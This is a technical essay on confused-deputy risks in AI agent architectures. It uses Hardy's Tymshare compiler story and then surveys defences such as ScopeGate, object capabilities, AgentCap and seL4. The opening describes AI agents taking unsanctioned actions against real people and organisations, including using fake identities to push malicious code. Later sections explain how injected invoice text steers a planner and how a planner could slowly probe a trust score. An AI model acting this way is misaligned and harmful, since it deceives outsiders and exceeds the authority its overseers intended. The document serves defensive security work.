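Nobody can draw a complete graph of what an AI system might bring about over the open internet, because millions of people and programs might respond to it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had disabled the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

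In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It had no permission to change the project, so it submitted the code as a proposed change and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. If the maintainer had complied, the agent would have had authority over the project, just as Bob has over Alice's file. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance had stopped them.

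The incident shows how far a permission can exceed the purpose for which an overseer grants it. A monitor that only checked whether internet access was allowed would have approved the same connections. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the agents' capability as broader than their intended authority. In Miller's terms, the agents had more authority than AISI intended. Because they acted directly, with no executor to check their proposals, the incident does not show how well a separate planner would have behaved or how many of the actions a good monitor would have stopped.

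AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting outsiders, and an error in some of the task instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the information they needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A planner's correct description of a limit is therefore weak evidence that its proposals will stay within it.

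AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks. Such controls reduce the agents' permissions, so the overseer has to predict the responses of fewer people and programs.

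## How a privileged program becomes a confused deputy

The third premise, that the monitor permits only what a granted capability covers, can fail when one program holds rights for several purposes. While doing one job, the program may use a right it received for another. A monitor that checks only whether the program holds the right will permit this.

Suppose the company also pays salaries through the executor, and the payroll office has granted the executor a capability to pay any employee up to 5,000. A line hidden in an invoice leads the planner to propose paying 4,000 into one employee's account. The capability that the head of accounts granted for the planner's proposals covers only the eight suppliers, up to 1,000 per payment. But if the monitor checks the proposal against everything the executor may do, the payroll capability covers the payment and the monitor lets it through. The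 planner has then caused a payment that no capability granted for its proposals allows, and the executor has become what computer scientists call a confused deputy.

### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from a "nearly true story" that Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. About eleven years earlier, Hardy worked with the computers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared machines. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes.

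The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare later had it collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also contained BILL, the file with the customers' billing information.

One user learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, which covered writing anywhere in SYSX, and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing information with the debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but could make the compiler overwrite it by supplying its name.

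### Why the obvious repairs fail

Hardy considered several checks the compiler could make on the file name. It could reject any file outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject files in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the code before that directory name existed, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject the name BILL, but that would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to change the compiler for each new one.

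The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler the right to write in SYSX. They did not change that code, and to foresee the problem they would have had to examine every situation where the compiler wrote a file. An overseer faces the same difficulty when adding a capability to an executor already in use. The payroll capability changed what a supplier proposal could do, but nobody in the payroll office had any reason to think about suppliers.

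Changing the operating system's rules did not help either. Each new clause that let programs open more files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke programs that people relied on. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

A narrower right would have limited the damage without removing the flaw. If that right had covered only STAT, the billing information would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy notes that any solution must protect that file too.

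Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting on authority from two sources. It had the rights of the user who ran it and its own right over SYSX. It should have used the user's rights for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Ambient authority is the term for rights that a program uses automatically because of its identity, without specifying which one it is using. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare the danger to arriving at a door and trying every key on the ring until one turns.

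Tymshare next added a command that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own rights and the user's before it opened a file. A request to open BILL with the user's rights would then have failed, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and the system also controlled access to things other than files, so the change was hard to extend. Hardy came to blame the use of separate mechanisms to name the output file and to grant the compiler the right to write to it. Hardy preferred to have the user supply a capability to the output file, which does both.

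### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that must manage authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into using that authority inappropriately. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, a discussion on a capabilities mailing list, defines it more briefly as a program that uses its permissions on a resource somebody else designated. Mark Miller added in the same discussion that, despite the name, the attack has nothing to do with confusing the deputy. The Tymshare compiler did exactly what its programmers had written.

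Hardy calls the Trojan horse the companion problem to the confused deputy. A Trojan horse is a malicious program that can use the rights of the person running it against that person. With a confused deputy, the program is honest, but its caller exploits the program's rights. Separating planning from execution protects the company from a planner that would abuse credentials, because the planner receives none. But it also creates the conditions for a confused deputy, because a program with rights now acts on requests from one without them.

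The operating system's access check at Tymshare correctly found that the compiler could write to the directory, so a more reliable version of the same check would have given the same answer. Credential theft is a different problem, because the thief uses the credential directly and needs no deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which examines security in systems of several AI agents, lists credential theft and the confused deputy as separate threats.

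In a discussion prompted by *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), Miller described the confused deputy as one of many bugs that give somebody more authority than intended. The nightly copy of the address book was one of these bugs but not a confused deputy, because the copying program used its rights only for their proper purpose.

Prompt injection is one way to cause the problem, but it is more useful to keep the two terms apart. The Tymshare user injected nothing, so a defence that filters out hidden instructions would not have protected the billing file. An injection that only spoils a summary does not use anyone's authority. Some writers nevertheless treat the two as nearly the same. *Delegation Without Trust* defines a confused deputy as an agent that injected content has manipulated into misusing legitimate authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for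 Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe injection as a variant of the problem, in which the agent acts on text from an outside source with the authority of the person it works for.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition that does not depend on injection. Let *R* be the set of permitted accesses, so that (*x*, *r*) ∈ *R* means that *x* may access resource *r*. An agent *a* acting for a logged-in user *u* is a confused deputy when it accesses *r* and

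(*u*, *r*) ∉ *R* but (*a*, *r*) ∈ *R*.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent shows the salaries, it has used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from a source the system has not authenticated and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. They distinguish this from the misuse of a legitimate tool, where the agent has permission to act but the action is not part of the task, such as looking up medical records when somebody asks for recipes. The salary request would pass checks for both problems because the employee has logged in and asked for exactly that query, so only a comparison of permissions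 reveals the problem.

### The executor as the deputy

In an ordinary AI agent, the language model chooses the actions and has the tools to carry them out, so the model itself is the deputy. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by having the database treat the field's contents as data. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it processes both instructions and data as text to continue. David C therefore recommends fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, and advises against using language models where the remaining risk is too high.

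A planner that only makes proposals is the caller without rights, and the executor becomes the deputy. An outsider can still deceive the planner, but an ordinary program now holds the credentials. David C thinks traditional confused deputies of this kind can be repaired. The separation is a substantial advantage because it moves the rights from a component that nobody knows how to make safe to one that engineers can fix.

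The most familiar repair is to make the deputy act with the caller's rights. This does not work when the caller is a planner without credentials, because an executor restricted to the planner's rights could not pay anybody. *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019) proposes a quick test in which Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service in the request. If Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the system is vulnerable. Every system with such a planner fails the test, because the planner has no permissions for the executor to use.

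The condition from Siu and colleagues gives a similar result if the planner takes the place of the user. The planner is not allowed to pay the paper merchant but the executor is, so even the ordinary payment of 740 would count as an attack. Their framework covers one agent acting for one user and does not fully address agents that delegate work to each other, so it was not designed for this case. Miller called Karp's test a great heuristic for finding the problem, but not a definition.

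In the same 2019 discussion, William Leslie suggested a further condition, which separates the two kinds of payment. An access counts as a confused deputy problem only if the request was not intended to give the caller limited access to the resource. The head of accounts intended to give the planner limited access to the company's money, through payments to listed suppliers, but nobody intended to let it pay employees. The executor therefore needs a record of which rights it may use for the planner's proposals, separate from the rights it holds for other work. With this record, the monitor can check a proposal against the correct capability, and the third premise holds.

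If a program doesn't keep a record of where a request came from, no later recipient can make up for the omission. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a product that passes on a request without preserving its original source, so the product itself appears to be the source. The bank receives supplier payments and salaries under the same company credential, so it cannot tell that a salary-sized payment began as a planner's proposal.

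AI agents make the record harder to keep than it would have been at Tymshare, where the compiler had two sources of authority. Surapani and colleagues note that the person who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The company running the agent and any helper agents add more parties. Their review therefore recommends making the decision at each tool call, when the system can establish whose authority the call uses and for what task. A broad credential issued at the start of a session doesn't establish either.

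### What three agent frameworks check

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether widely used software for building agents makes such a decision. It follows the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit from the point where a model requests a call to the point where a tool carries it out. The first three are libraries that connect language models to tools, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit lets agents use the payment company's services.

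All three restrict which tools an agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, but the restriction works through menus of tools and limits on keys, and the tools need not be capabilities in Hardy's sense. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks the calls that fail.

LangChain finds the requested tool by name, usually checks that the input has the right form, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on the model's values. If no such tool exists, it reports this to the model and does not treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit allows only a fixed list of actions, and its keys can be restricted, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of customer, amount and currency. Checking the form of these values cannot catch a malicious choice, because an attacker's account number has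 the same form as a supplier's.

The audit concerns defaults, and developers can add stricter checks. LangChain's documentation describes a component that pauses a call for a human decision, but the developer has to add it and specify which tools it covers. The documentation also warns that if the reviewer changes a call substantially, the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. A clerk who corrected a payment amount could therefore trigger a second payment. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not report a specific vulnerability in any of the products.

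To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock payment system and scripted a model output that requested changing the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal process made the change, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. Because the request was scripted, the demonstration shows how the software handles a bad request, but not how often a model will make one.

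A companion benchmark separately measured how often models attempted an unauthorised call when an attack presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the call 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.9 per cent for 15 flagship models. Results varied widely even among the flagship models, as one never attempted the call and some others often did. The wording of the attack also mattered. GLM-4.7 attempted the call in 28.3 per cent of cases when the injected text was crude, and in every case when the text fitted the task. A company cannot safely rely on its planner to recognise such requests.

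### Five checks on each call

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and uses fixed rules rather than a language model. Each tool call goes through five stages, shown in the table for the payments example.

| Stage | What ScopeGate refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A tool that the policy does not list | A refund, if the policy covers only payments |
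| Authorisation | A value missing from the approved list for that part of the call | A payment to an employee's account |
| Money ceiling | An amount that is not an ordinary number from zero to the limit | 1,400 to the paper merchant |
| Idempotency | A call without a trusted identifier that marks repeats of the same operation | 740 to the paper merchant with no such identifier |
| Default deny | Anything that has not passed every earlier stage, or that causes an error | A proposal that ScopeGate cannot read |

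Authorisation is the stage that the three frameworks lack by default. It would stop the payment of 4,000 to an employee, provided the company keeps separate policies for the planner and the payroll office. If both used one policy with a shared list of payees and a limit of 5,000, the employee's account would be on the list, and ScopeGate would approve the payment and become a confused deputy itself.

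ScopeGate's refusal by default also doesn't cover every value in a request. The published algorithm checks the amount and any other values for which the policy gives an approved list, but lets the rest through. If the payment tool also accepted an email address for the receipt, and the policy had no list for it, the planner could have receipts sent to anyone. The idempotency stage checks only that an identifier is present, so something else has to detect repeated identifiers.

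Mellafe Zuvic first tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attacks, including disguised account names, invisible characters, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. None got through the final version. An earlier version had failed on the special value "not a number" because it checked whether the amount was above the limit, and that comparison is always false for this value. The final version requires the amount to be a real number within the permitted range.

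In a second test, a language model had 40 rounds to get an unauthorised call past ScopeGate, which gave a reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed, nine other calls were malformed, and two legitimate calls went through. Xiang's design withholds such reasons from the planner, but in this test they did not help the attacker succeed within 40 rounds. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls. In simulated payment tasks, three models attempted an unauthorised payout in every trial, and ScopeGate refused each one.

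These numbers are too small to establish low error rates by themselves. If the 29 attempts were independent, a true success rate of almost 10 per cent could still plausibly produce no successes. Similarly, a system that wrongly refuses a quarter of legitimate calls might accept all 10 in the test. The design gives a stronger reason for confidence, because a correctly written comparison rejects any account that is not on the list. The tests were therefore mainly a search for programming mistakes, and they found one. They did not cover longer campaigns, attacks that exploit timing, or attempts by several agents to corrupt the policy.

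None of the five stages checks whether the company owes the money, so the invoice for undelivered paper would pass them all. ScopeGate can make the third premise true for the calls that pass through it, but it can't make the fourth true.

### Keeping the model out of the policy

ScopeGate is only as reliable as the source of its lists and limits. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a language model's output, even indirectly. This applies when people write the policy, when a session starts and whenever the system updates its rules. The policy must also stay the same throughout a conversation. If the planner could add accounts to the approved list, the hidden sentence that led it to propose paying an attacker could also lead it to approve the attacker's account, and the monitor would only be comparing one output of the planner with another.

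This does more than prevent the planner from editing the monitor's files. It also rules out the nightly copy from the address book and, less obviously, having a clerk type a new supplier's bank details into the list from the planner's summary of an invoice. The clerk would have to get the details elsewhere, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

The rule is hard to follow for a company that uses AI in much of its office work, because it makes no exception for a list that a model drafts and a person approves. Relaxing it would make the monitor depend on how carefully that person reads the draft. If the company follows the rule, ScopeGate, like Fokou's monitor, gives the same verdict on a proposal whatever led the planner to make it, even if that was a flaw somebody planted during the model's training.

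## How object capabilities prevent some misuse

Hardy's preferred fix was to have the user give the compiler a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. The object-capability model applies this idea to a whole system. Its programs are objects, each with its own code and a private store of references to other objects. An object can affect another only by sending it a message through a reference. Miller defines a reference as an indivisible combination of an object's designation, permission to use it and the means of reaching it. A capability is a reference to anything other than plain data.

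In an object-capability system, a program cannot make up a reference the way it can make up a file name. It can use any data it can work out, such as a number, but a message that contains only data gives its recipient information and no access. This matters for an AI planner because its proposals are text.

### Four ways to obtain a capability

An object can come to hold a capability in only four ways:

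- Initial conditions: it held the capability when the system started.
- Parenthood: it created the other object, and so received the first reference to it.
- Endowment: its creator gave it some of the creator's own references when it was made.
- Introduction: an object with references to both parties sent one of them a reference to the other.

In the payments example, a set-up program could hold the bank credential from the start. The program creates a small object that can pay only the paper merchant, and so holds the first reference to that object. It endows the object with access to the bank, then introduces the object to the executor. The executor can now pay the paper merchant but holds nothing that would let it pay anyone else.

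Every new connection depends on references that already exist. If no chain of references links the planner's part of the system to the payroll, no series of messages can create one. An overseer needs only the graph of references to check whether such a chain exists.

### The compiler with capabilities

Miller and colleagues list seven properties that distinguish security models, and two of them are relevant to the confused deputy problem. "No designation without authority" means naming a resource always conveys the right to use it. "No ambient authority" means a program has to select which right it is using.

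With both properties in place, the Tymshare attack would fail. The staff give the compiler a capability to the statistics file, STAT, and the compiler uses it only for statistics. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to one of their own files, and the compiler writes there without checking the file's name or location. The attacker knows that the billing file is called BILL but has no capability to it. Sending the compiler the word "BILL" achieves nothing, because the compiler has no operation that turns a word into an open file. The compiler therefore never has to decide whether to allow the request.

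STAT is also safe, as Hardy required, because customers have no capability to that file either. Someone with proper access to the SYSX directory can still send output there, which one of the failed repairs would have prevented.

A careless programmer could still mix up the two capabilities and write debugging output to STAT. Miller and colleagues accept that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not rule them out.

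The same approach can work for ordinary users without extra security prompts, because choosing a file can also authorise a program to use it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) describes a hypothetical word processor that starts with no access to any file. When the user picks a document from a menu, the operating system opens it and gives the program access to that document alone.

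### Confinement and revocation

In the object-capability model, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she also holds a capability to Bob. An overseer can therefore keep rights from Bob by leaving him unconnected to anyone who holds them. Critics have long claimed that capabilities spread uncontrollably and can't be revoked. Miller and colleagues trace both claims to thinking of capabilities as keys that a holder can copy for anyone.

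Most capability systems block an attack that Earl Boebert described in an influential 1984 argument against them. He imagined a computer with a secret level and an open level, where secret programs may read open files but not write to them. An open program saves its capability to write to an open file inside that file. A secret program then reads the file, picks up the capability and uses it to copy secrets to the open level. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so permission to read the data in a file does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. The exception is a "password capability" system, in which a capability is a string of bits and anyone who learns the string can use it.

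Revocation works through an intermediary. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob her access to Carol. She creates a forwarder, gives Bob a capability to it and keeps a switch that turns it off. Bob's messages reach Carol through the forwarder until Alice uses the switch. After that, Bob still holds his capability, but neither he nor anyone he passed it to can use it to reach Carol. The head of accounts could keep a switch like this for each supplier. Removing a supplier at noon would then stop the next payment to it, even if the executor had stored the capability that morning.

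### Attenuation and macaroons

A forwarder can also pass on only some messages. This makes it possible to derive a weaker capability from a stronger one, which is called attenuation. For example, a head of accounts who holds a capability to pay any listed supplier up to 1,000 could derive one that pays only the paper merchant, once, up to 740. Whoever holds the weaker capability cannot recover the stronger one, because they have access only to the forwarder.

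Macaroons apply attenuation to credentials that programs send over a network. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes them as bearer credentials with caveats, or conditions of use, that can only narrow what the bearer may do. A caveat might set an expiry time. Cryptography binds the caveats into a chain, so a holder can add a caveat before passing the macaroon on but cannot remove one.

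However, a bearer credential works for anyone who presents it. Macaroons limit what a recipient can do, but unlike object references, they do not by themselves control who can receive them. If a planner held a macaroon as text, an instruction hidden in an invoice might lead it to include the macaroon in an email.

### Names or handles

The model implies a dilemma for a planner that only makes proposals, although Miller did not write about AI planners. The planner can refer to things by name, as in "pay the paper merchant 740", but the executor then has to look up the name and use its own right to pay. The planner supplies the designation and the executor supplies the authority, as the user and the compiler did at Tymshare. Miller and colleagues warn that separating designation from authority and recombining them later is likely to produce confused deputies. Many exploits against coding agents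 have a related cause, according to Commey's *Names Are Not Objects* (2026). A check approves a name, and a later step connects that name to a different object.

The alternative is to give the planner capabilities to include in its proposals. It could then refer only to what somebody had given it, so it couldn't refer to an employee's account. But the separation was meant to keep such rights away from the planner. If a capability worked directly at the bank, the planner could use it without going through the monitor.

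This second option has a smaller downside than it seems, because the planner already has authority over any payment that the executor will make at its request. A capability that worked only inside a proposal would not add to that authority. It would record the planner's previously unrecorded influence as a permission that the overseer could inspect, narrow or withdraw.

### Handles that work only inside a proposal

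A middle course is to give the planner handles, pieces of text that refer to capabilities kept on the trusted side. The head of accounts might issue eight handles, each for payments of up to 1,000 to one supplier's bank account. The planner writes "handle 3, amount 740", and the monitor looks up the third capability on the list granted for the planner's proposals.

Capability-based operating systems work in a similar way. A program refers to a capability by its position in the program's own list, which the system stores where the program cannot alter it. The number 3 need not be secret, because it would refer to something else, or nothing, if another program sent it. Names are therefore dangerous because of where the system looks them up, not because they are text. At Tymshare, the system looked up "BILL" among everything the compiler could reach. A name is much safer if the monitor looks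 it up only among the rights granted to whoever sent it.

Handles of this kind stop the salary payment, because the planner has no handle for any employee. They also block the path through the address book: the nightly copy might add a stranger to the supplier list, but the planner could not propose paying the stranger until somebody issued a ninth handle. The company would reopen the path if it automatically issued a handle for every new name on the list.

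Several recent designs use parts of this arrangement. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an agent receives opaque handles in place of protected data. Each handle has at least 128 random bits, and a wrong guess produces only a generic refusal. With a million handles in use, a trillion guesses would have less than one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of finding one. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* ties each short-lived token to one agent's identity, so nobody else can use a stolen token. Revoking a token also revokes those derived from it. *Turn* (2026), a programming language for agents, represents a credential by the service provider's name alone and loads the secret only when a request goes out. This protects the secret from theft, but a planner could still misuse a broad credential that it never sees.

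The old problem can return when a planner holds eight handles, because the planner is then itself a deputy with rights for several purposes. A line in the paper merchant's invoice might lead it to use another supplier's handle. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) makes the general point that possessing a token does not show that its use continues the authority of the original request. One remedy is for the clerk who forwards an invoice to attach the handle for that supplier, and for the monitor to accept no other handle during the task. Someone other than the planner then has to identify the supplier, because if the planner does it by reading the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice may end up choosing the handle.

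The arrangement suits a company with a stable list of suppliers better than one that often pays new payees, because an overseer has to issue a handle for each one before the first payment.

### Tests with function-level capabilities

The benefit of capabilities depends on how narrow they are. For *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of AI agents that pays suppliers. It runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with computer-checked proofs of its security. One agent can only approve payments and another can only make them, because each holds a capability to a single function of the bank tool. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel attaches an identifying number that the agent cannot change, so the payment agent cannot approve its own payment by claiming to be the approval agent.

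Alhindi then tested single agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads during simulated tasks. Over three runs of 249 attack cases, attacks succeeded 48 per cent of the time when the agent held a capability to every function, and 7 per cent when it held only the capabilities its task needed. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls to functions for which the agents held no capability.

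Every successful attack in the restricted configuration used only functions the task required. About half sent money to the attacker through the function the agent needed to pay a bill, because a capability to send money does not specify the recipient. A separate capability for each payee would address this, but nobody can issue one in advance for a payee who first appears in the bill.

The 7 per cent also depends on how the language model, GPT-4o-mini, responded to the hidden instructions. To simulate an attacker in full control of the agent, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. The kernel stopped 181 of 248 attacks, so 27 per cent got through. The 27 per cent is more relevant to a planner with aims of its own, because such a planner would not overlook a useful function.

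Both figures are favourable to the design because Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's own solutions. An overseer who had to grant functions before seeing the task would probably grant more. The restriction may also have made the agents less useful. When not under attack, restricted agents completed 58 per cent of tasks and unrestricted agents completed 68 per cent, but with only 37 tasks the difference was not statistically significant. seL4 has been proved secure in certain configurations, but the prototype did not run in any of them.

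### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds checks on the contents of each call. The model proposes a tool and its inputs and states a purpose. If the proposal satisfies the policy, a policy engine issues a signed token for one kind of action on one resource. Only that agent can use the token, and only in that session. A gateway checks the token just before the tool runs. In the banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

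An agent can delegate a token to another agent only in a weaker form. The action and resource stay the same, the lifetime and number of calls cannot grow, and each delegation must reduce the number of further delegations allowed.

AgentCap takes the first side of the dilemma, because the model still refers to payees by name. The token covers transfers from the account, but the model supplies the recipient, so a separate rule rejects any recipient who appears only in untrusted text. The model also supplies the stated purpose, so Suresh and Gao do not treat it as evidence of good intentions. They use it only to tie the call to a purpose the policy allows.

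The tests of AgentCap used 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. The last column shows the drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
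| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The remaining attacks on GPT-4o either sought only a misleading reply, which no check on tools can stop, or used gaps in the policy. Some of the gaps were inputs that the policy did not protect, and others were fields that nobody had labelled untrusted. GPT-5.4 worked under policies with the same gaps, so its zeros show only that these attacks did not lead it to use them. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, wrote the policies by hand and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

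AgentCap is also meant to discourage planners from testing the monitor's rules. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after every refusal, to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. After the second refusal the agent loses the right to change anything, and after the third it loses all its rights. But each normal call closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1, so about 79 normal calls would bring the score back to 0.8 after a first refusal. A planner could therefore keep testing the rules as long as it did so rarely.

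### The intersection rule

Tallam's five-plane architecture limits a deputy by considering everyone who delegated the task to it. Let *K*<sub>0</sub> be the capabilities of the person who started the task and *K*<sub>1</sub> to *K*<sub>n</sub> those of each later party in the chain. The last party may use only

*K*\* = *K*<sub>0</sub> ∩ *K*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *K*<sub>n</sub>,

where ∩ means "what both sets contain". Each party can also pass on only capabilities it received, for no longer than it may use them itself. Tallam argues that this rules out the confused deputy, because the deputy can never use more authority than its caller has. In the payments example, the head of accounts has no capability to pay employees for this task, so the salary payment lies outside the intersection even if the executor can make such payments for the payroll office.

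If the planner has no capabilities, the intersection is empty and the executor cannot pay anyone, which is the same problem that arises when the executor acts with its caller's rights. The company could leave the planner out of the chain, but then the rule would place no separate limit on the planner. Otherwise the company has to grant the planner some capabilities, and a cautious way to do so would be to grant handles that work only inside proposals.

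Customers of Hardy's compiler had no right to write to STAT, so strictly intersecting their rights with the compiler's would protect the billing file but also stop the compiler from recording statistics. The compiler therefore needs a separate chain of authority for each job. It still has to choose the right chain, because the intersection rule only limits authority within a chain.

The evidence for the architecture is mostly theoretical. Tallam argues for its main guarantees but does not prove them formally. A working version of the decision-making core enforced attenuation in every trial and took less than 10 microseconds per decision, but Tallam has not tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents. *Agent libOS* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining the limits on the program, the task and the budget at each operation.

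### Proposals written as programs

Many agents now write short programs instead of requesting one action at a time. Miller treats a program's variable names as the counterpart of positions in an operating system's capability list, which makes them natural handles. If the planner's program contains the variable "paperMerchant", the executor's environment determines what it refers to. A program that refers to an employee's account fails if the environment contains no variable for that account.

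*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the programming language Scala to check such programs before they run. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value could use, and rejects code that uses a capability its type does not declare. For example, if a program has access to a folder only during one block of code and tries to keep a function that would read the folder later, the compiler rejects it because the function depends on a capability that will have expired.

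Their system, TACIT, also keeps secret data in a container that accepts only functions without capabilities. The agent's code can transform the data but cannot send it anywhere. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in either agent's output. Without the container, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5 per cent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 per cent. In the 11 trials where the user's own request was malicious, Sonnet revealed secrets in two and MiniMax in eight.

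The restrictions had little effect on performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing checked Scala than when calling tools in the usual way. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gain to the clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. On a set of real software problems, the one model they tested solved 41.7 per cent with checked Scala and 43.3 per cent with ordinary tools.

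The guarantee relies on the compiler, the library that supplies the capabilities and the software that runs the checked code. Scala's compiler is far too large to verify in the way Anderson wanted, and its capability tracking is still experimental. The checks do not cover what an outside program does after the agent's code starts it, or information leaked by how long a calculation takes. They also do not establish that a program does the right thing, so the compiler would accept code that pays for paper that never arrived.

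## Influence through the values and choices in a proposal

A planner with handles for only eight suppliers cannot have the executor pay anyone else, but it still decides which of the eight get paid, how much and when. This kind of influence can be enough to make a deputy misuse its rights. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believe is the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks, and used it to show which of these attacks capabilities stop and which they don't.

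### A definition of the attack

The definition applies to programs in a small language. Memory consists of cells, each with an owner, and code may write to a cell only if it has at least the owner's level of authority. A program runs in stages with different levels of authority. One stage is blank, and the adversary may fill it with any code, which runs with the adversary's authority.

Such a program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for each protected cell and whatever code the adversary inserts, at least one of these conditions holds:

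- the adversary could not have changed the cell's final value by inserting different code;
- the adversary could have written that final value to the cell directly, using only its own authority.

Let *v*(*c*) be the cell's final value when the adversary inserts code *c*. Either *v*(*c*′) = *v*(*c*) for every other code *c*′, or some code running with the adversary's authority alone can leave *v*(*c*) in the cell. In the first case, the adversary has not attacked the cell because it has no influence over the value. In the second, it did not need a deputy because it could have written the value itself.

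Hardy's compiler fails this test. A customer who names the billing file can change what the compiler writes to it by submitting a different program, even though the customer has no right to write to that file.

### Attacks that capabilities let through

Suppose the deputy may write to a protected cell *H*, and the adversary may write only to another cell, *A*. The deputy's code is a single line that copies *A* into *H*:

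*H* := *A*

Whether the adversary puts 41 or 42 in *A*, *H* ends up holding that number. The adversary has changed the final value of *H* even though it could not have written either number there directly, so both conditions fail. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attack on a database through a web server that has permission to write to the database and passes on whatever a visitor typed.

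The adversary does not even have to supply the value. In another example, the deputy's own code contains both numbers, and *A* holds either true or false:

if *A* then *H* := 41 else *H* := 42

Nothing passes from *A* to *H*, but the adversary still determines what *H* contains.

Both patterns occur in the payments example. The executor copies the amount, 740, from the planner's proposal into its instruction to the bank, as the deputy copies *A* into *H*. When the planner writes "handle 3", it selects one of eight capabilities the company already holds, much as the adversary selects 41 or 42.

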